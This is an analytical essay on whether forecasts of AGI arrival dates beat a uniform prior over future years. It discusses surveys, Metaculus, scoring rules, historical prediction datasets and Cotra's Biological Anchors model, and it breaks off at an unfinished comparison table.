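# Do forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive tell us more than a uniform prior over future years?

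## What a timeline forecast says and how it can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A timeline forecast gives a date for its arrival or, more usefully, a set of probabilities spread over many dates. Researchers have collected such forecasts in surveys since at least 2009, and forecasting websites now update theirs continuously. The simplest alternative is a uniform prior, which gives every year in a stated window the same probability, so each year in a century-long window gets 1%. People who follow the subject disagree about whether the published forecasts are any more informative than a uniform prior.

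An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates the disagreement. On 24 March 2023, Leong (2023) reported the forecasting platform Metaculus's latest dates in a post titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and found them concerning. Guy Raveh downvoted the post, saying that Metaculus forecasts about AGI "aren't more reliable than chance" and that people shouldn't defer to them. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, and thought that a uniform prediction over future years would be obviously worse than Metaculus. Mukobi agreed that nobody should defer to the forecasts, but took them as rough averages of what informed people think and thought it useful to see how they had changed. Raveh replied the next day that the forecasts "give no more information than flipping a coin" to decide whether AGI comes in one period or another, and that no default distribution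 came to mind.

So the two used different baselines. A uniform prior over the next hundred years gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten, while a coin flip between "the next ten years" and "later" gives it 50%. Whether a forecast does better than chance depends on which of these, if either, counts as chance.

### Where the dates come from

The oldest source is the survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers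 and 15% took part. The respondents know the technology but were not chosen for their forecasting skill, and Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Users enter a probability, or a whole distribution for a date question, and can revise it as often as they like. The headline figure, called the community prediction, is a running median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In mid-2026, the median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

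A platform question needs a test that somebody can check, and the tests can look odd. To count as the "weakly general" AI in the title of Leong's post, a single system has to pass a Turing test (hold a conversation well enough to be mistaken for a person), score 90% on a set of language puzzles that require common sense, reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. These benchmarks stand in for a machine that could automate all labour or scientific research, but as David Mathers remarked in the same thread, nothing in tests of this kind requires such a machine.

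Other forecasts come from selected panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, LEAP puts new questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters give the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

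The medians of 2030, 2047 and 2050 are therefore answers to three different questions, and some of the gap between them comes from different definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think the need for checkable criteria probably makes the platforms' dates earlier, since a narrower target is easier to reach.

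### Reading a distribution over years

Alongside its median of November 2030, Metaculus gave the lower and upper quartiles, 26 March 2028 and October 2036. A quarter of the pooled probability lies before the lower quartile, half before the median, and three quarters before the upper quartile. Subtracting gives 25% for the two and a half years from the lower quartile to the median, and another 25% for the six years from the median to the upper quartile. The distribution is skewed to the right, as one would expect, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. Early in 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) still had 1.7% of its probability beyond the end of 2199. Reporting only "2030" omits that forecasters thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive outside a span of eight and a half years.

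LEAP's dates need one more step, because they are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' 2050 amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The year in which the overall chance reaches 50% is nearer to 2057. (Roughly, because the medians of two separate answers need not multiply exactly.)

In surveys, "median" can mean either the year by which one respondent thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive (their 50% year) or the middle value of all respondents' 50% years. In the 2012 and 2013 survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median 50% year was 2040, while the mean was 2081. The answer form allowed years up to 5000, and a few very distant answers can raise a mean by decades.

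Grace and colleagues pooled their answers differently. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the pooling call for judgement. The wording of the question matters at least as much. The half of respondents who were asked to supply years for fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the half who were asked to supply probabilities for fixed years gave a 50% chance within 34.

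### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which uses the probability the forecaster gave to what happened as the score, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, and all the rules that matter for AGI forecasts are proper.

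The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

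$$\text{Log score} = \log_2 p_{\text{outcome}}$$

Higher log scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores −0.51 and a coin flip scores −1, so the forecast is ahead by 0.49 bits. Doubling the probability given to the true outcome adds one bit. On yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus "Baseline score" is this lead over a coin flip multiplied by 100, so an 80% forecast earns +68 if the event happens. On date questions, Metaculus measures the lead over a flat distribution instead, so its scoring uses both Raveh's idea of chance and the one Mukobi suggested. The log score falls sharply when an overconfident forecast is wrong. By the FAQ's figures, which use natural logarithms, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

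The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a date question as a bundle of yes-or-no questions (has it happened by the end of 2027? by the end of 2028?) and averages the Brier score over them:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(F(t_k) - o_k\bigr)^2$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) averages the squared gaps between $F(t_k)$ and $o_k$ over a set of dates, where $F(t_k)$ is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date $t_k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if it has and 0 if it has not. As the dates get closer together, the sum in this average becomes an integral. Suppose a milestone is certain to occur between 2027 and 2030, and a forecaster gives the four years 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. The running totals are 10%, 40%, 80% and 100%. If the milestone comes in 2029, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16, 0.04 and 0, and the CRPS is 0.053. A uniform prior over the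 four years scores 0.094, which is worse.

The log score and CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently, so a claim that a forecast beats the uniform prior should specify the scoring rule. Suppose a second forecaster also puts 40% on 2029 but puts the other 60% on 2027. The log score depends only on the probability given to the correct year, so the two forecasters tie, each 0.68 bits ahead of the uniform prior. On CRPS, the second forecaster gets 0.18, about twice as bad as the uniform prior, because 60% of the probability was two years off. Young's *Scoring Rules* describes the log score as local and CRPS as global for this reason.

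### Calibration, sharpness and information

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is desirable but can be easy to achieve. Suppose that 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 90% on half of the questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 come true. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because their forecasts are sharper, meaning that the probabilities are closer to 0% or 100%. Young equates a lower Brier score with better calibration, but these two forecasters are equally well calibrated and have different scores. Sharpness alone isn't enough either, since a forecaster who puts all their probability on 2027 is as sharp as possible but may be badly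 wrong. Proper scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together.

That gives a usable meaning to Raveh's word "information". A forecast carries more information than a baseline if it has the better expected score under a proper scoring rule. With the log score, if $q(y)$ is the true chance that AGI arrives in year $y$, the expected lead of a forecast $f$ over a baseline $b$, in bits, is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 \frac{f(y)}{b(y)}$$

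Suppose the baseline assigns a 1% chance of AGI arriving to each year of the next century, while a forecast assigns 4% to each of the first twenty years and 0.25% to each of the remaining eighty. The forecast then puts 80% on the first twenty years, and it scores 2 bits better than the baseline if AGI arrives in that period and 2 bits worse if it arrives later. It is therefore more informative than the baseline exactly when the true chance of AGI within twenty years is above 50%. If the true chance is 60%, the forecast's 80% is well off but still scores 0.4 bits better on average. If the true chance is 45%, the forecast is right to go higher than the baseline's 20%, but it overshoots by enough to score worse on average.

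Nobody can do this calculation in practice, because nobody knows $q$. The usual remedy is to average scores over many resolved questions, but there are none for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event that has not occurred, so forecasts of it have no track record. Even its arrival would give only one score. In the example above, that score would be either +2 or −2 bits, which would not show whether the forecaster had skill or luck.

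The years that have passed without AGI are of limited help in comparing forecasts with a uniform prior. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022. A uniform prior over the hundred years from 2013 also gives 10% by the end of 2022. HLMI did not arrive, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. Evidence to distinguish them has to come from elsewhere, mainly from scores on AI questions that have resolved, and it is relevant to AGI only if skill at those questions carries over.

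The thread under Leong's post contains three claims about timeline forecasts. Raveh says they do no better than chance. Mukobi replies that they clearly do better than spreading probability evenly over future years, and adds that changes in the forecasts show how informed opinion has changed, even if no single date deserves trust. The first two claims are about expected scores, and they conflict only if Raveh and Mukobi mean the same baseline. A forecast could beat a uniform prior over the next century and still do no better than a coin flip at choosing between two particular decades. Mukobi's second claim is about the forecasters, and it bears on AGI itself only if the later forecasts have a better expected score than the ones they replaced.

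## The case that timeline forecasts are no better than chance

Raveh didn't defend the claim at length, but another reader of the thread pointed out that some of Metaculus's Brier scores on AI questions were about as bad as always answering 50%. The fullest argument for the claim is older and concerns AGI itself. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether AGI is the kind of event whose date experts can predict, then examined 95 published predictions.

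The theoretical part draws on psychologists' research into when expert judgement is good. Experts tend to do well when the same problem recurs often, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Without feedback, their performance drops sharply. A researcher who predicted in 2012 that AGI would arrive in 2040 has to wait 28 years for feedback and gets it only once. Armstrong and Sotala list ten properties that help or hurt expert performance, and they found that only one clearly favours AGI forecasters, because everyone expects some errors in their predictions.

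Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People can often predict how long a project will take if it needs only work and money. Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) is an extreme case, in which many engineers' efforts average out to a steady trend. Predicting when somebody will have a new idea is much harder. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012, even though they could state exactly what needed proving. With AGI, nobody knows which insights are missing, if any are. Many of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala read said that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Those are predictions about grind, and they work only if no new insight is needed, which the predictors often didn't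 try to show.

This is a good reason to expect little skill, but it doesn't show how little. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts that AGI has several features of areas where experts predict badly, but notes that nobody on the team had investigated how badly. A forecaster can be much worse at predicting when AGI will arrive than a meteorologist is at predicting rain and still beat a uniform prior. The theory also suggests that forecasters might improve by splitting the problem up and practising on related questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus users do practise this way, though whether it helps them forecast AGI is a separate question.

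### Ninety-five predictions

The data came from Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median response. If a predictor dated only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

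Some of this needed guesswork, because "within thirty years" could be a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that the method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean much the same thing by both.

The resulting dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates were later than 2100. But many predictions placed human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. Of 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones.

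A popular explanation for the bunching is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, but nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival explanation, the "Maes–Garreau law", which is the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

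If forecasters do choose twenty years out of habit, that is a more serious objection than Raveh's. Over a third of the predictions fall within one ten-year span, so they are far from uniform. People who choose twenty years out of habit are confident without being informed, and they will do worse than the uniform prior unless twenty years happens to be right. Armstrong and Sotala advised increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline "dramatically", which would bring the forecasts closer to a uniform prior.

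### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that the public version of the dataset had no column saying who was an expert. It did have a column recording how each predictor had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts.

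The label seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates therefore counted as non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, counted as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error.

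Armstrong then redid the comparison with better groups. Among researchers who work specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. So the groups do differ, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" and still saw a tendency to favour 10 to 25 years in every group but the last.

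Grace's team also cleaned the dataset by removing survey results, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. The AI Impacts version has 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, and 2101 for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, though there were only six people in that last group.

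The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts have no special knowledge, but it doesn't show that they have any or that their forecasts are accurate. People who think AGI is near are more likely to go and work on it, so the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher may reflect who enters the field and not what they learn there. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that the gap ranged from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to sixty or more between the least optimistic. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and gives it as a reason to be uncertain about timelines.

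### Failed predictions and selection

The finding that failed predictions resemble the rest has a separate problem. A prediction can fail by a given date only if its own date has passed, so the failures are bound to include too many short predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an imaginary history in which, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of predictors say ten years, a third twenty and a third thirty. By 2011, all three of the 1980 groups have been wrong, two of the 1990 groups, and one of the 2000 groups. Half of the failed predictions are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all predictions were. The failures therefore look different from the whole even though people's habits never changed. If the failures in the real data look the same as the whole, then older and newer predictions probably came from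 different distributions, which is close to the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Comparing predictions made before and after 2000 gives the sceptics more support, because both groups show much the same spread in how many years away they put AGI. The exception is six predictions from before 1980, which all gave less than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. AI Impacts takes the general similarity as some evidence that people don't base their predictions on information about the world, since the world changed a good deal over those decades without changing how far away people put AGI. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they had limited time to change.

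It can be rational to predict every year that AGI is about twenty years away. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. Each year until it arrives, that person will say that AGI is as likely as not within about 23 years. This may be a reasonable belief for someone who has learned nothing about how close AGI is, and sceptics allege more or less that forecasters have learned nothing about it.

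It is also unclear whom the dataset represents. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 predictions to three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search that started from a different social network might have found different dates. The predictions still cluster at around twenty years after the spreadsheet error is corrected, but they come from people who volunteered them, many of whom knew each other.

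### Was AGI always twenty years away?

The best check on the stereotype is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from 1972, which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, all of them worked in machine intelligence or close to it. The poll asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and offered five answers. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post that Armstrong put up on Sotala's behalf, lists the 63 replies:

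| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Only about a quarter of respondents said twenty years or less. The median answer was fifty years, and Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is further away than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. The form had no option between twenty and fifty years, so some respondents may have thought 35 and rounded up. Even so, they were no more optimistic than later respondents, and they far outnumber the individual predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI collection.

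Armstrong and Sotala took the poll as a sign that people who volunteer predictions are more optimistic than the mainstream of their field. Comparisons at AI Impacts also suggest this. People answering surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements, although about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference.

Muehlhauser's reading of the history also counts against the idea that AI researchers have always predicted AGI within twenty years. Some did at first. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, guessed in 1962 that it would arrive in 1978, and in 1970 that it would arrive in about 1994. But one of the most famous examples is doubtful. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", and Minsky denied having said it. After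 about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the MIRI search found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992.

Michie's respondents weren't especially accurate, however. When Grace wrote in 2015, only the 17 who said twenty years or less had turned out wrong. The 20 who said fifty years have since turned out wrong too, bringing the total to 37 out of 63.

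We can also roughly compare the poll with a uniform prior by treating the share of respondents who gave each answer as a probability, though this is crude because nobody asked them how confident they were. The poll then gives 27% to the first twenty years, 32% to the next thirty and 41% to everything later. A uniform prior over the century from 1972 gives nearly the same figures, at 20%, 30% and 50%. Since AGI didn't arrive in the first fifty years, the uniform prior beats the poll by 0.28 bits on the log score, and a prior over two centuries would beat it by more. One result can't establish much, but this one supports the sceptics better than the twenty-year stereotype does, because it gives no sign that the experts of 1972 collectively knew more than they could have got from a uniform prior.

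### What disagreement shows

Armstrong and Sotala also argue from how widely the predicted dates vary. We listen to experts because we think their training leads them to the truth. If equally trained people reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what produced those conclusions, and we have no special skill at choosing between them. Sarma and colleagues find that people today often disagree widely about timelines even when they have similar training, work in the same organisations, look at the same data and mean the same thing by AGI.

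Most of these people must be wrong. If a hundred experts each name a different year of the coming century, at most eleven can be within five years of the right one. But AI Impacts points out that the predictions may still be informative when pooled. Suppose that fifty of the hundred name years in the first quarter of the century, and the other fifty name later years. Most of them will still miss by a long way, but their pooled predictions give a 50% chance of AGI in the first 25 years, where a uniform prior gives 25%. If 50% is the true chance, the pooled forecast beats the uniform prior by about 0.21 bits on average. A wide spread of opinion doesn't by itself show whether everyone is guessing, or whether AGI really could come at very different times and the experts' pooled odds are about right.

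Pooling forecasts cancels out errors that differ between forecasters but not errors they share, which helps the sceptics' case. For example, AI Impacts thought in 2015 that predictions were probably too early by something like decades, mainly because optimists are more likely to become experts, and to a smaller extent because exciting predictions are more likely to be published. Survey answers also change with the wording of the question, which suggests that respondents don't have a settled view to report.

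Forecasters can share a bias towards early dates and still know something about when AGI will arrive. AI Impacts concluded that AI predictions were less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". Sarma and colleagues, who are critical of the current methods, think that some of the inputs are informative, including trends in computing power, how much money investors are willing to risk, and scaling laws, which are regularities in how AI models improve as their developers use more data and computing power. People may not turn these inputs into good dates for AGI, but a forecaster in 2026 has more evidence to use than Michie's respondents did.

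### Recent sceptics

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the most persistent recent sceptic is Yarrow Bouchard, who says that numerical guesses about AGI, including Bouchard's own, "have very little meaning or value" and may be worse than no guess at all. Bouchard mainly criticises *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards AGI. In December 2025, *AI 2027* added a disclaimer that its forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had said in an interview that if current methods stalled, the missing breakthroughs would probably come within a decade or so, perhaps between 2030 and 2035. Bouchard asks how anyone could know that they won't come in the 2070s or the 2130s, and sees no historical precedent for predicting when somebody will discover new basic science.

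Bouchard bases this on an argument from the physicist David Deutsch that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. That seems right about content, but dates are different because one can estimate how often a field solves its open problems without knowing any of the solutions. The estimate will be rough, as Armstrong and Sotala said of all predictions about insight, but it may still be better than a uniform prior.

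Bouchard thinks the numbers do harm because readers mistake intuitions for measurements, and because arguments about dates crowd out technical discussion of what current AI systems lack. Both could be true even if the forecasts were fairly good. They are reasons to present forecasts differently or talk about them less, but they aren't evidence of how the forecasts would score.

Bouchard also cites failed predictions by prominent people. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Both predictions were too early, though by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The older evidence gives most reason to distrust bold predictions volunteered by individuals, as these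 were. Their failure is weaker evidence about the median forecast of a large group.

Published critics mostly make different complaints. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats contradictory dates as part of how hype about AGI works. Claims that AGI is imminent support calls for investment and light regulation now, while claims that it is decades away let the promise survive any number of disappointments. The paper's examples include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who in 2011 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028; Amodei, who in 2024 said it could come as early as 2026 or much later; and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who in 2025 said it would begin to happen in 2030. These dates are quite close together. Company leaders disagree more sharply with the researchers who think current methods can never produce AGI. The leaders' interest in early dates is a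 good reason not to count their agreement as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the dates are wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the question itself. In an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads through society over a long period rather than on a sudden breakthrough. If they are right, a precise date for AGI and a uniform prior over dates mean equally little, so the objection doesn't favour either.

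Bouchard, by contrast, does give a number, putting the chance that AGI arrives within ten years at well under 0.05%. A forecast of 0.05% scores 0.15 bits better than the 10% from a century-long uniform prior if AGI doesn't arrive in that decade, and 7.6 bits worse if it does. The forecast does better on average only if the true chance is below about 2%, so making it is a substantial claim to know something about when AGI will arrive. David Mathers made the same objection in the discussion, arguing that someone who thinks nobody can predict technology five years ahead shouldn't also be very confident that AGI isn't near. Bouchard replied that the figure was only a subjective guess, given because people on the Forum wouldn't engage without a number.

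## The case that timeline forecasts beat a uniform prior

Timeline forecasts can beat a uniform prior even if nobody knows when AGI will arrive. They only have to move probability towards the right years on average, and the log score leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose a uniform prior gives a 20% chance of AGI within twenty years, and the true chance is 40%. Any forecast between 20% and about 62% then has a better expected score than the uniform prior.

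Mukobi thought it obvious that forecasters beat a uniform prior and didn't argue for it. Researchers who run surveys and review forecasts have given three reasons: some inputs to AI progress follow regular trends, averaging many opinions removes individual errors, and AI researchers know which problems remain.

### Regular inputs

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers and asked why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee progress. They admitted that breakthroughs look hard to predict, and cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they pointed out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular, even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable.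 They saw similar trends in how well AI systems played games and recognised images.

This partly answers Armstrong and Sotala's point about insight. If AGI needs hundreds of small insights, they may average out to a steady trend, as engineers' efforts did in Moore's law. No such averaging is possible if AGI needs one big insight. Tetlock's result is also less damaging than it sounds, because crude extrapolation may be much better than a uniform prior, and AI forecasters can use it.

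The clearest trend is in computing power ("compute"). Sarma and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is at least a millionfold per decade. They rate compute and investment as highly robust signals, scaling laws as medium, and specific AGI dates as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. Investment may deserve a lower rating, since the companies that spend most on AI also make some of the boldest claims about AGI and may be spending partly for fear of falling behind a competitor.

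Forecasters can use a trend in compute even if nobody knows how much compute AGI needs. Suppose AGI will arrive within the next 100 years, once compute passes some unknown level, and each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices. If compute grows fivefold a year for ten years and then 10% a year for ninety, about 65% of the tenfold increases happen in the first decade. That decade should therefore get about 65% of the probability, whereas a uniform prior gives it 10%.

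### Averaging and expertise

The 2016 survey's defence of expert forecasts also relied on averaging, which often does much better than a randomly chosen individual. How much better depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each of $n$ forecasters has a typical error of $\sigma$ years, and any two forecasters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

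When a hundred forecasters are each typically off by twenty years, their average forecast is off by about two years if their errors are independent, but by about fourteen if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so the forecasters' errors are probably correlated. The average would still be more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it could be less accurate than a uniform prior.

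Grace and colleagues argued in their 2023 survey that AI researchers can make educated guesses because they know the technology and its past progress, though they may know less about the non-technical factors. Respondents distinguished between easier and harder problems. They thought AI would probably manage most of the survey's 39 tasks within ten years, but put wiring a new house 17 years away and researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper 19 years away.

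Their dates for general AI are less reassuring. The survey's even-odds date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. In the 2016 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no detectable difference. Where researchers went to university shouldn't matter so much if their dates were based on knowledge of the remaining obstacles. By 2023, though, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than the rest. Expertise is the weakest of the three reasons, at least for AGI itself.

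### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model is a detailed attempt to use trends in compute to estimate the probability that transformative AI will arrive in each future year. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first estimated the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

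Nobody knew the answer, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and weighted them by plausibility. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as the human brain, but with different "horizons". A network's horizon is roughly how much experience it needs before its developers can tell whether a change has improved it. The weights below are Cotra's, and the medians come from a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

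| Anchor | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Brain-like power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
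| All animal brains over the course of evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra then adjusted for transformative AI not having arrived yet. The largest training run of 2019 had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP, so Cotra ruled out anything below that and reduced the probabilities up to $10^{27}$. This removed about 30% of the probability from the human-lifetime anchor and barely changed the higher ones.

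The next step was to estimate when developers could afford each amount. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these trends multiply "effective compute" by about 2.5 a year. Ignoring the limits on growth and the faster spending that Cotra expected before 2025, the wait is

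$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{compute needed} / \text{compute used now})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The most heavily weighted anchor requires 300 billion times the $10^{23}$ FLOP of 2020, which implies a wait of about 29 years, until 2049. The full model runs this kind of calculation over the whole range of compute estimates and gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

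### What the model got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the premises of Cotra's forecast held up very well but that its date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. Progress since 2020 has come largely from building huge data centres, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. But Alexander puts the current range of serious opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

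The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later measured about 200%. Cotra had relied mostly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had halved every 16 months, or a 68% gain in efficiency each year. Cotra lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. Later research found that progress is slower on an old, simple benchmark than on broad abilities, because most of the easy improvements on it have already been made. Cotra had said in the report that this part of the model had received the least thought.

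Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress cuts the wait in the simplified calculation from 29 years to about 15, which gives a date of 2035. So one badly estimated input can move the answer by more than a decade, even when the model's structure is sound. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute as a whole grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, which cuts the wait to 11 years and gives a date of 2031. That estimate also includes faster growth in compute itself, partly from longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

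The model can be informative even if its median is wrong. The table compares it with a uniform prior over the hundred years from 2021 to 2120. The last column shows how much better the model's log score is than the prior's if transformative AI arrives in the period shown.

| Arrival | Biological Anchors | Uniform prior | Lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
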